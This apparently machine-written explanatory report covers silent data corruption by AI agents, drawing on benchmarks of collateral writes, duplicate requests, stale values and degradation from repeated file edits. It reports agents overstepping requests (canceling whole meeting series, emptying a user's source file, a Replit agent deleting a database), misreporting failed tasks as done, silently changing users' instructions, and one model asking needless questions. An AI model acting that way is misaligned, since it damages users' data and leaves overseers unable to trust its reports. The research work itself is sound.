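# Silent data corruption by autonomous AI agents: how it happens, how to find it afterward, and how to repair it

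## What silent data corruption is and why ordinary checks miss it

Silent data corruption is a wrong change to stored data that raises no error and passes the checks in place. Engineers have used the term for about two decades to describe faults in disks and processors. AI agents can now cause it too, as they edit files, update databases and keep business records with little human review. An agent can write a value that has the right format and sits in the right column but is false. Other programs then rely on that value, sometimes for days, before anyone notices.

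### Agents, writes and state

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human approval between steps. Each tool call is a request to a program, for example to query a database, edit a file or send an email. The model reads the reply and then chooses its next call. Many tool calls only read data. A write is a tool call, or part of one, that changes stored data or sends something outside the system.

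The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for this distinction. A tool's maker can mark whether the tool modifies its environment, whether the change is destructive or only adds something, and whether repeating the call is safe. The labels help a program decide whether to ask a person for confirmation before a call. But they describe the tool, not the individual call, so a mistaken call carries the same labels as a correct one.

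The state is the full contents of the files, tables and records that an agent can reach at a given moment. For example, an imaginary shop keeps two tables. The customers table has 10,000 rows, one per customer account, each with a customer number, name, address and email. The orders table gains 2,000 rows a day, each with an amount and the customer number of the person who placed the order. The customer number links the two tables.

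Databases group writes into transactions. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a transformation of state that is atomic (all of it happens or none of it), durable (its effects survive failures) and consistent (it is a correct transformation). Suppose a program moves a customer's orders to another account and then deletes the old account. Both steps belong in one transaction, so that a crash between them cannot leave the old account in place with no orders. Database software can guarantee atomicity and durability whatever the writes contain, but it can test correctness only against rules that somebody has written down.

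According to Kalumin and Deshpande's *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), most databases enforce only a few kinds of rules: keys (no two rows share an identifying number), conditions on a single row (an amount is not negative) and links between tables (every order points to a customer who exists). Broader rules are usually in the application code between users and the database, which agents now often bypass. Kalumin and Deshpande asked two models to write database commands for six scenarios, each subject to a rule that the prompt did not mention. None of the 60 resulting commands contained any check. The models could hardly have guessed some of the rules, such as a cap of five students per advisor, so the result is better evidence of the danger of leaving rules out of the database than of carelessness by the models.

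The remaining checks are mostly surface checks, which are routine tests of form, such as checking that the format is valid, the row count is right, the test suite passes, or a success message appears.

### From faulty hardware to mistaken agents

*Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) defines silent corruption as data changing unintentionally without any errors or warnings. A small program at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked for it by writing a known pattern to disk, reading it back and comparing the two. It found roughly 1,000 incidents on about 170 of the 3,500 or so machines it checked.

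The usual defense against such faults is a checksum, a short number computed from a block of data and stored beside it. When the system reads the block, it recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one. If a fault has changed the data, the two won't match. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues) reports more than 400,000 such mismatches across 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. It also describes faults that checksums miss. Sometimes a drive reports a successful write but never performs it, so the old data stays in place with its old checksum, which still matches. To catch such faults, the storage systems in the study also recorded, with each block, which file it belonged to.

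Processors can produce wrong data before any checksum exists. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced one case at Facebook in which files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One core of one processor computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1 to the power 52 right. The software therefore skipped files that had contents, and the machine's logs recorded no errors. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with silent faults. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) observed that most system software implicitly assumes a processor will stop when it fails.

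The term is still used for corruption caused by hardware faults. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that such faults disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks.

When an agent writes a wrong value, by contrast, every machine involved may be working correctly. According to PostgreSQL's *Data Checksums*, the database updates a page's checksum whenever it writes the page and verifies the checksum on every read. An agent's mistaken write therefore replaces the data *d* with *d′* and its checksum *h(d)* with *h(d′)*, so the two match on every later read. The checksum can confirm that the data is what was last written, but not that it is correct.

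Error codes have a similar limit. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) measured it by sending altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors, of the kind that agents use as tools. When a request broke a rule that the service had published in machine-checkable form, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in published interface descriptions had a machine-checkable rule. The agents' models detected the resulting silent failures in only 12% of cases.

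*Accuracy*, a guide to one entry in the ISO (2008) data quality model, distinguishes syntactic accuracy (whether a value is valid in form) from semantic accuracy (whether its meaning is right). If a customer's first and last names are in swapped columns, the values are syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. Hardware faults can damage either kind of accuracy. Agents are good at producing well-formed text and commands, so their errors tend to be semantic, the kind that surface checks are least able to catch.

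### A precise definition

An agent corrupts data when the state it produces differs from the state the task should produce in something that later work depends on. The corruption is silent when no step raises an error and the produced state passes every surface check in place.

The last condition excludes trivial differences. When two duplicate accounts are merged, it rarely matters which customer number survives, so several end states can be correct, and *s\** stands for any of them. The words "in place" make the definition depend on which checks a particular system runs. The same wrong write can be silent in a system that only counts rows but detected in one that also compares addresses.

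A check cannot compare *s′* with *s\** because nobody has *s\**. A shop that already had a correct merged customer list, for example, would not need an agent to make one. Checks instead test properties that *s\** must have, but many wrong states have those properties too.

A deleted database is not silent data corruption. The imaginary shop takes an order every 43 seconds on average, and the first order after a deletion would fail with an error. The loss may be enormous, but people know about it and can start recovering the data. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database, and that the user restored it even though the agent had said this was impossible.

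The same job can produce both visible and silent failures. Shaik, Sultana and Shaik (2026), in *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation*, simulated an automated pipeline that combined two companies' customer databases using fixed rules and string matching, with no language model making the decisions. With the pipeline's quality checks switched off, about 1,030 records per run failed to load. An operator would see those failures, but not the 39 to 55 sales records per run that the target database accepted with a blank sales stage.

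### Twelve wrong merges

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to merge duplicate customers, because people who forget a password tend to open a second account. The agent finds 400 pairs of customer rows that share a name. For each pair, it keeps one row, changes the customer number on the other row's orders to that of the kept row, and deletes the other row. In 388 pairs, both rows belonged to one person, but in the other 12 they belonged to different people with the same name. For instance, customers 1042 and 7315 are different people named Maria Garcia, and all of 7315's orders are now recorded under 1042.

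This mistake is easy to make because many people share names. Thousands or even tens of thousands of people can have the same first and last name, according to the CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching*. In it, the US consumer finance regulator warned companies against matching people on name alone.

After the merge, the shop runs its usual checks.

The shop started with 10,000 customers and the agent reported 400 merges, so the expected row count is 9,600. The table has 9,600 rows, and the check passes. The correct count is 9,612, because 12 of the merges should not have happened. The check misses this because the expected count comes from the agent's own report, so it tests only whether the agent made as many merges as it reported. Merging any 400 separate pairs of customers would have passed, even pairs chosen at random.

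The check on links between tables passes because the agent moved the orders before deleting the rows. The check requires only that each order point to an existing customer. Customer 1042 exists, so orders linked to her pass whether or not she placed them.

Order totals match to the cent because a merge changes the customer number on an order but not the amount. The total for each Maria Garcia is now wrong, but the check misses this because it adds up the whole table, not each customer's orders.

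Format checks also pass, because the kept row was a real customer's and had a valid email and address. The merge tool returned a success message, but that meant only that the merge had gone through.

Success messages can be even weaker evidence than that. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for agents, describes a case in which an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. By its account, every visible step looked successful and the user received a clear report of success, but the stored state was different. In Kalumin and Deshpande's trials, telling the models the rules led to a related problem. In 40 of 60 trials, the model wrote a command that changes nothing and reports no error when the change would break a rule. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example from data analysis in which a query runs without errors but groups the data by the wrong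 key.

The simulation by Shaik and colleagues is the closest measured parallel to the shop. In runs on up to 383,973 source records, no record went missing, no link pointed to a missing account and the sales totals matched exactly. In separate runs of the same pipeline, about 9% of the pairs of company accounts it matched were different companies. Nearly all of these errors came from a seemingly safe rule that matched companies with the same web domain, which merged subsidiaries with their parents. For individual people, whom the pipeline could match using email addresses and employers, the error rate was about 0.3%. The shop's 3% falls between the two. The data was synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real companies, but the totals would still match because merging accounts doesn't change the sum of their sales.

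### Why delay makes repair harder

Every night the shop recalculates each customer's credit limit from past orders and emails them a statement. On the first night after the merge, both jobs run on the merged records, so Maria Garcia of account 1042 gets a credit limit based on two people's purchases and a statement that lists a stranger's orders among her own. On the third day a customer calls to ask about purchases she did not make.

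If someone had caught the mistake within a minute, the shop could have restored the old customer rows and order numbers from a saved copy and lost nothing. After three days, restoring that copy would also erase 6,000 new orders. The shop could instead repair the current data in place, but that takes more work each day. Someone must first find the 12 wrong merges among the 400. The saved copy shows who placed the older orders, but not the new ones. If the 24 affected people order at the average rate, they place about five orders a day, so by the third day some 15 orders have a customer number that may refer to either of two people. The shop has to work out who placed each one from the delivery address, or ask the customers.

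Three runs of the nightly jobs add 36 wrong credit limits and 36 wrong statements to the list. The shop can recalculate the limits, but it may already have accepted or refused orders because of them, and each of those decisions needs its own review. The statements are worse because, as Vanlightly points out, nobody can unread an email. Correcting the database won't change the fact that one Maria Garcia now knows what the other buys.

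Three days is a moderate assumption. *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* (Kaffes) puts the time to notice an agent's mistake at hours or days. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports that silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days in the one production agent system it studied. After 60 days, the shop would have taken 120,000 new orders since the bad merge, and about 300 of them would be in doubt.

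## Writes to the wrong record or beyond the request

The shop's agent did what the manager wanted 388 times and something else 12 times. Wrong writes are often mixed in with correct ones like this because a short request leaves the agent to work out which record to change, how much of it to change, what else to change, and whether its last call succeeded. An agent can get one of these wrong and still complete the task.

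### One canceled meeting

Suppose the manager tells an agent to cancel Thursday's stock review. The calendar has a weekly stock review, and a ticket in the shop's task tracker lists what this week's meeting would cover.

The agent first searches the calendar. If two events have nearly the same title, it has to pick one, and the calendar will accept a cancellation of either. It then picks an operation. Calendar tools often have one call for canceling a single meeting and another for the whole series, and both remove Thursday's meeting. The agent may also add a comment to the ticket it came across, saying the review is off, though nobody mentioned the ticket. If its call to email the participants times out, it may send the email again. If a colleague moved the review to Friday after the agent read the calendar, the agent may cancel a meeting that the manager wanted to keep.

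*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called SABench, has a definition that separates the unwanted writes from the requested ones. Let *W* be the set of writes the agent made and *A* the set of writes the user authorized. The collateral damage is everything in *W* that is not in *A*:

*CD* = *W* \ *A*

Each write in these sets consists of a tool, an action, a target record, the changed fields and a mark for whether anyone outside the organization can see it. If the agent cancels Thursday's meeting, cancels the series and comments on the ticket, then

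*W* = {cancel Thursday's meeting, cancel the series, comment on the ticket}

*A* = {cancel Thursday's meeting}

*CD* = {cancel the series, comment on the ticket}

If an agent is asked to cancel a Thursday meeting and deletes the whole recurring series, a test that checks only whether Thursday's meeting is gone will pass. The manager discovers the error a week later, when nobody turns up.

SABench makes one addition to *A*, so an agent that replies to, forwards or files an email may also mark it as read. When a request is ambiguous, *A* is empty, because the agent should ask before it writes anything. If a user asks to cancel Thursday's stock review and there are two, canceling either one without asking counts as damage, even if the agent guesses right.

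The formula misses some errors. An authorized write that the agent never made is in *A* but not in *W*, so only the goal test can catch it. Because *W* is a set, two identical writes count as one, so an authorized email sent twice causes no collateral damage by this definition. The formula also needs a complete *A*. Benchmark designers can write one for each task, but the shop's manager had no list of the true duplicates.

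### What SABench found

SABench has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks built from 47 templates. Every task contains a trap: an ambiguous request, a look-alike record, a change that could send notices to outsiders, or a linked record that the model might edit unasked. Eleven models did each task once, for 2,211 runs. Each model received the complete starting data and was told to ask if a request was ambiguous. A program then replayed each run's writes on the starting data and checked separately whether they met the goal and whether they were authorized.

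The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 252 (12.8%) also caused damage, but 192 of those were on ambiguous tasks. Ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal, even when the agent guessed. On the 156 clear tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) caused damage, which is the better estimate of how often these agents did a clearly stated job and also changed something else.

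In one clear task, the user asked the agent to reply to a client's email complaint about a slow service. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and then commented on a linked internal ticket.

The models differed much more in damage than in success. Their goal rates ran from 85.6% to 95.5%, while their damage rates ran from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Gemini had the lowest damage rate, but it also appeared to stop and ask an unnecessary question on 17.3% of the clear tasks, more often than any other model. When the researchers told three of the models to get confirmation before writing to outsiders or to records the user had not named, damage fell by 52% to 71% on the 115 tasks tested, but the goal rate also fell by 13 to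 17 percentage points.

Damage occurred in 22.1% of runs when the target record was linked to others, as in a series, an email thread or a family of tickets, and in 9.4% when it stood alone. The benchmark's counts suggest a narrower explanation than that links lead agents to make extra edits. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Target record | Damage, all tasks | Damage, ambiguous tasks | Damage, clear tasks |
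|---|---|---|---|
| Stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Can reach outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Has related records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Belongs to a series, thread or ticket family | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |

Linked records were riskier than isolated ones only when the request was ambiguous. In those cases, agents usually asked which record the user meant when the candidates were separate, but usually guessed when they were linked. The evidence for this is thin, since only eight of the ambiguous tasks involve a series, thread or ticket family.

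SABench counts writes made without permission, whether or not they do harm, and some people would welcome the extra comment on the ticket. Three people judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, they would have allowed a write that SABench counted as damage, so the benchmark probably overcounts a little. The overall rate halves to 7.6% if only writes visible to outsiders count. *OverAct* (2026) proposes finer grades of excess: going past the user's literal words, doing something the user would not want, and creating legal, financial or personal risk. SABench comes closest to measuring the first, which is the mildest.

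The tasks were also designed as traps, so the rates do not describe ordinary office work. With one run per task, they cannot show how much a model's results vary between attempts. The models date from early 2026.

### Newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks at five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel booking company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consultancy's support desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows the company's written policy and changes its databases. Afterward, a program compares the databases with the one correct end state. The attempt fails if there is a wrong value, a missing change, an extra change or a duplicate record.

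Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, passing 66.5% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3%. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, failed 106 on every attempt, and passed the other 160 only some of the time. For those 160 tasks, one successful trial run would have been poor evidence that the next would succeed.

The failures were often hard to see from outside. Of 121,680 attempts by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In 80.9% of the failed attempts, the agent had made at least one change and ended the conversation as if it were done. Of the failed attempts, 77.6% left a wrong value and 43.3% left something that should not exist, such as a second ticket for the same problem. Agents therefore made unwanted extra changes in 28% of all attempts. The best agents probably do better, since the pool includes much weaker models and failed about twice as often as Claude Opus 5. But extra changes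 were not rare, even though these tasks, unlike SABench's, were not designed to provoke them.

Coding agents can also complete a task while causing damage. To build *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models slightly reword the requests in programming tasks that already had tests. They chose the best 150 rewordings that led an agent to pass the original test but also cause a particular harm. Four stronger models not used to build the benchmark, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of these tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm.

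In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same text again if it is run twice. An agent met that condition by emptying the file it had copied from. The merged file was correct, but the user had lost an original file. Chen and colleagues selected the tasks because other agents had already made mistakes on them, so the results are weak evidence of how often such harm happens in general. They do show that stronger models repeat many of the mistakes of weaker ones.

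### Losing the place in a long list

An agent can also start on the right record and later write to the wrong ones. Say the shop has a list of corrected addresses in the same order as its customer table, and the agent copies them across one by one. If it skips line 57, customer 57 and everyone further down will each get a real, well-formed address that belongs to the next customer in the table.

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) introduces a test of this called Long-Transduction. A model reads a long list, performs a simple operation on each line and writes out the result. The operation may be adding numbers, sorting a few codes, looking up words in a dictionary or rearranging a table. The input and output together range from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest lists can have thousands of lines.

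Seven open-weight models completed the full test, and their average accuracy fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest lists. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best throughout, but its share of correct items dropped from 90.9% to 55.4%. Only 41 of its 240 longest documents had no errors.

Removing line numbers from the longest lists cut accuracy by about two thirds in both the sorting and lookup tasks. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. Without numbers, the test matches output to input by position, so one missing line can make all the later ones wrong. The shop's address list would go wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to give an agent customer numbers rather than relying on list order alone.

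The sorting errors could also pass surface checks, because the models often wrote a correctly sorted line after they had stopped copying the right codes from the input. Willette and colleagues conclude that the models understood the operation but lost their place.

This test had models write out long answers by themselves, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. An agent that can run code could process the list with a short program, without having to keep its place. The results leave out closed models, which often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification in pilot runs.

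### Sending the same write twice

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $40. The service makes the charge, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived, so it risks charging the customer twice if it tries again and not at all if it doesn't. It should check the list of charges before trying again.

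Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on such failures in six simulated services and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked before retrying. When the write had gone through and only the reply was lost, these six models made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

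Checking for an existing charge before retrying does not help if the first request is still in transit. The agent finds no charge and sends a second request, and both go through. The six strongest models made duplicates in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered a request twice and the agent saw no error, the figure was 74%.

Better reasoning cannot fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Li proves that an agent will write twice if the delay is long enough, provided the agent relies only on checking and always completes the task when a request really is lost. The proof covers services that cannot recognize a repeated request and set no known limit on the delay. An unreliable check can lead to more duplicates than no check at all. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of writes they could look up, compared with 13% of comparable writes they could not. They usually asked a human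 operator when they had no way to check, but otherwise trusted the result of a check made too early.

These figures may be lower than in ordinary use, because every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, the share of runs with duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% across six models. The user would seldom hear about the duplicates, because in 90% of the runs that had one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

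### Acting on values that have changed

When an agent reads a value, the value becomes part of the text that the model works from. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that it stays there unchanged, so the model goes on treating it as current until the agent reads the record again or receives notice of a change. The resulting error has a simple form, which *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines for systems with several agents. Let an agent read a value at time *r* and write at time *w*, and let another agent change the value at time *u*. The write is stale if

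*r* < *u* < *w*

and the new value differs from the one the agent read. The same thing happens when a person or an ordinary program makes the change. An agent that pauses to reason or make other calls between reading and writing leaves more time for it.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) changed a value in the middle of a task to see whether agents would notice. In one set of tasks, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and a session's location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks. It succeeded in 2 when given a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

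The same model, Claude Opus 5, did much better at approving insurance claims. The reimbursement limit changed after the agent had read it, but Claude Opus 5 checked the policy again and approved the right amount in all 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 got the amount right in 1 of 10 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The wording may partly explain why Claude Opus 5 did better here than in the clinic tasks, since the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions gave no similar hint. The samples are small, but the clinic result suggests that even a strong agent may not recheck a value without a specific reason to.

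Agents can also overwrite one another's work. In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same stored value at once, and in all 20 trials some of their work disappeared without an error because the storage kept only the last write. Any programs sharing that storage would have the same problem, but running several agents on one job makes it more likely.

An agent can also write a bad record when a tool changes and the agent keeps calling it the old way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a calendar service to schedule a meeting. The service stored participants in a field called "attendees", which it then renamed "guests". For the next meeting, an agent received a tool description with the new name but still used the old one. The service ignored the unknown field, accepted the call and stored a meeting with no participants.

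Across six models and several changes of this kind, agents new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents that had learned the old version succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. In 347 of their 348 failed runs, the agent told the user the task was done.

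## Content lost or altered when agents edit files repeatedly

Suppose the shop keeps its prices in a text file of 1,000 lines, and the manager asks an agent to correct the price on line 412. The agent can rewrite the whole file with the new price, or it can send a command that replaces only line 412. Either method may correct the price, but rewriting the whole file can also change the other 999 lines.

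### Why rewriting a file is riskier than editing a line

A language model produces text one token at a time. When it rewrites a file, it generates every unchanged line again, and on any of them it can drop a digit, skip an entry or tidy up something that looked odd. Losing the place in a long list, as the models tested by Willette and colleagues did, is one way this happens. If the chance of a slip is *p* per line and slips are independent, the chance that a rewrite changes at least one of *n* untouched lines is

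1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a hypothetical rate of one slip per 10,000 lines, rewriting the price list once would alter at least one line that should have stayed the same about 9.5% of the time, and rewriting it ten times would do so about 63% of the time. Real slips tend to cluster, but the risk grows with the length of the file and the number of edits even when the model is very accurate.

In a bounded edit, the agent specifies which lines to replace and provides the new text. An ordinary program then replaces those lines and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent can still enter a wrong price or specify the wrong line, but any damage is limited to the lines it specified, and a reviewer knows where to look.

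*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from scientific papers drafted by AI. A draft describes a neural network encoder with 12 layers and later cites a source that does not exist. Rewriting the text fixes the citation but also changes the 12 layers to 16. Replacing only the faulty line fixes the citation without changing the layer count. Both versions produce a clean PDF, so checking that the document builds does not reveal the changed number.

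### An edit and its inverse

It is hard to test whether a model preserved a file it was asked to change, because somebody would first have to write out the correct result. Researchers at Microsoft avoided this problem in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of long editing jobs, by having models make an edit and then reverse it. If both steps go well, the file returns to its original contents, which the researchers already have.

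The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python code, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, about six per domain. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but irrelevant to the tasks. Each task has two instructions, one to make an edit and one to reverse it.

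Suppose the document is a ledger of 40 expenses. The first instruction is to split it into one file per expense category and record the original order in a separate file. The second is to merge the files back into one ledger in that order. The model gets the second instruction in a new session, with no memory of the first session. It should return the original ledger, but suppose it returns only 38 expenses, three of them with the wrong amount.

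A program written for that domain compares the original and returned documents to measure how much of the content survived, ignoring harmless differences such as extra spaces. The measure varies by domain. If the ledger program counted intact expenses, this ledger would score 35 out of 40, or 87.5%.

The next round trip starts from the damaged ledger and uses a different task. After ten round trips, which the researchers count as 20 interactions, the score is

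score = 100 × sim(*D*₀, *D*₁₀)

where *D*₀ is the original document, *D*₁₀ is the document after the tenth round trip, and sim is the domain's measure of similarity, from 0 to 1. The comparison is always with the original, so an early error keeps lowering the score unless a later step happens to repair it.

A model could get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged each time. To see whether models did this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It judged that the models had carried out the instruction at least partly in 93.8% of the steps, but only partly in 16.7%. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. The scores also measure only preservation, so a poor edit loses no points if the model can undo it perfectly.

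### Scores after 20 interactions

The researchers tested 19 models, the newest from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with a score of 80.9, but it still lost or altered about a fifth of the content. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. On average, these three models lost or altered a quarter of the content. GPT-4o, tested in a version 16 months older than that of GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7, so models improved quickly.

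Several further tests with GPT-5.4 show what makes the damage worse. Only rows that describe the same set of documents are directly comparable.

| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Main test, without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Main test, with basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| One document per domain, varied edits | 94.7 | 66.9 |
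| One document per domain, same edit each time | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| Five domains, 1,000-token documents | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Five domains, 10,000-token documents | 90.1 | 59.9 |

A short test would have missed most of these effects. Removing the distractor files raised the score by 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten. The gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from about 7 points to more than 31. When GPT-5.4 repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, it lost relatively little after the first few rounds, but new kinds of edit led to new kinds of mistake. The shop's price list would go through varied edits, since staff might sort it one week and split it by supplier the next.

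The damage continued past 20 interactions. In a run of 100, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, although it lost content more slowly in the second half.

All four OpenAI models tested with tools scored between 3 and 9 points lower than they did without them. The tools let a model read, write and delete files, run Python scripts, and leave the distractor files unopened. But the only tool for writing directly to a file replaced its entire contents, so a model had to write a script to change one line and keep the rest. The result is therefore evidence against basic tools, but it provides little evidence about tools that edit only part of a file.

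Python files were an exception, losing less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Models generally did better on repetitive, numerical and highly structured files than on ordinary prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents. So an agent's good record with code is weak evidence that it will preserve the shop's contracts or customer notes.

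### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Most of the damage behind GPT-5.4's average score of 71.5 happened in large drops rather than bit by bit. Round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points caused 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and an even larger share for the other 18 models. In many other round trips, the models returned the document almost perfectly.

After 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one large failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points to large failures across all its runs. Since only 55% of the runs had any, those runs must have lost an average of about 48 points, or almost half their documents' content.

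The leading models also made small errors, but they had large failures later and less often than other models. GPT-5.4 had a large failure in the first round trip in only 14% of its runs. Someone who checked only the first edit would usually have seen a good file, but in about 41% of all runs the first large failure came later.

When errors are clustered in some files, a reviewer who opens only a few may miss the damaged ones, so reviewers need to check more files than they would if the errors were spread evenly to get the same assurance. But a loss of 10 points in one step is large enough to notice if someone compares each version of a file with the one before it.

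### Stronger models alter more than they delete

Missing content is easier to notice than wrong content. If the 40-expense ledger comes back with 38 expenses, a row count will reveal the loss but not the three wrong amounts.

The researchers separated the two kinds of loss by counting items before and after a round trip, in the 38 domains where a count made sense. Let *c* be the number of items afterward divided by the number before, capped at 1, and let *s* be the similarity score on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

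deletion = 1 − *c*

alteration = *c* − *s*

For the ledger, *c* is 38/40, or 0.95, and *s* is 0.875. Deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and alteration for 7.5. Because the method relies on counts, if the model deleted an expense and replaced it with an invented one, that would count as an alteration.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller in a separate analysis that labeled individual failures by type, where deletion made up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

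Combining these shares with the overall scores suggests that most of the improvement from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 came from deleting less content, a kind of damage that a row count would have caught anyway. GPT-4o lost about 85 points, roughly 24 of them from alteration. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 27 points, roughly 20 of them from alteration. These figures are rough because the shares come from 38 domains and the scores from all 52. GPT-4o also had much less surviving content left to alter.

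Some alterations may not be copying errors. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business writing requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed what the user had asked for in 42.8% of them. These requests were for new drafts, not edits to existing files.

### Why similarity scores and model judges miss the damage

Writing a separate program for each of 52 domains is a lot of work, so the researchers tested whether general methods could do the same job. They used each method to rank 9,851 returned documents, then measured the rank correlation with the domain programs' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

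The best general method was to have GPT-5.4 read both documents and rate how similar their meaning was. Its correlation was 0.63 overall, but this included easy cases, such as files that had lost most of their text. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, the correlation fell to 0.47, so its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Measures based on matching characters or words had correlations of around 0.40. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, had a correlation of only 0.28, partly because it could process only the start of most documents.

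Character and word matching gave documents lower scores for harmless changes in form. The model judges and the methods that compare overall meaning often gave damaged files high scores because those files still looked much like the originals. For example, a ledger that lists a $1,250 expense as $1,520 has the same topic, layout and length as the original, and differs by two characters.

These correlations treat the domain programs' scores as correct, but the programs can also be wrong. The researchers checked them by removing parts of documents. Deleting 4 of 40 entries, for instance, had to lower the score by at least 10%. That test gives good reason to trust the programs to detect missing content, but it is less informative about subtle alterations. Even so, a model's opinion that two files match is clearly weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

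### How far the result applies to real systems

After the study drew attention, Microsoft clarified that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test of work that a user hands over with little checking between steps. It does not measure a model's overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction, and the experiment's simple tools do not represent a product built for a particular kind of work. Microsoft added that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialized tools and human oversight.

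The 25% figure may not apply to every office agent, because in the experiment no program compared the new file with the old one and asked the model to fix mistakes, and no person intervened. A bookkeeping product could easily check after every edit that the ledger still has 40 expenses and the same total. But Microsoft gives no figures for how much such checks help, and both checks would pass if two expenses swapped amounts.

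Some features of the benchmark also make it easier than real work. Its documents are short, and longer ones were damaged more. Its instructions state exactly what to do, whereas real users often leave things out and clarify them later. The benchmark therefore can't show how much damage a well-designed product does. Tests of complete agent products on ordinary office files come closer to measuring that.

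### Office files have contents that users don't see

A spreadsheet can look right and still be damaged. Besides the visible values, it contains formulas, hidden sheets, links between cells and rules for what users may enter. An agent that preserves only what appears on the screen can break any of these.

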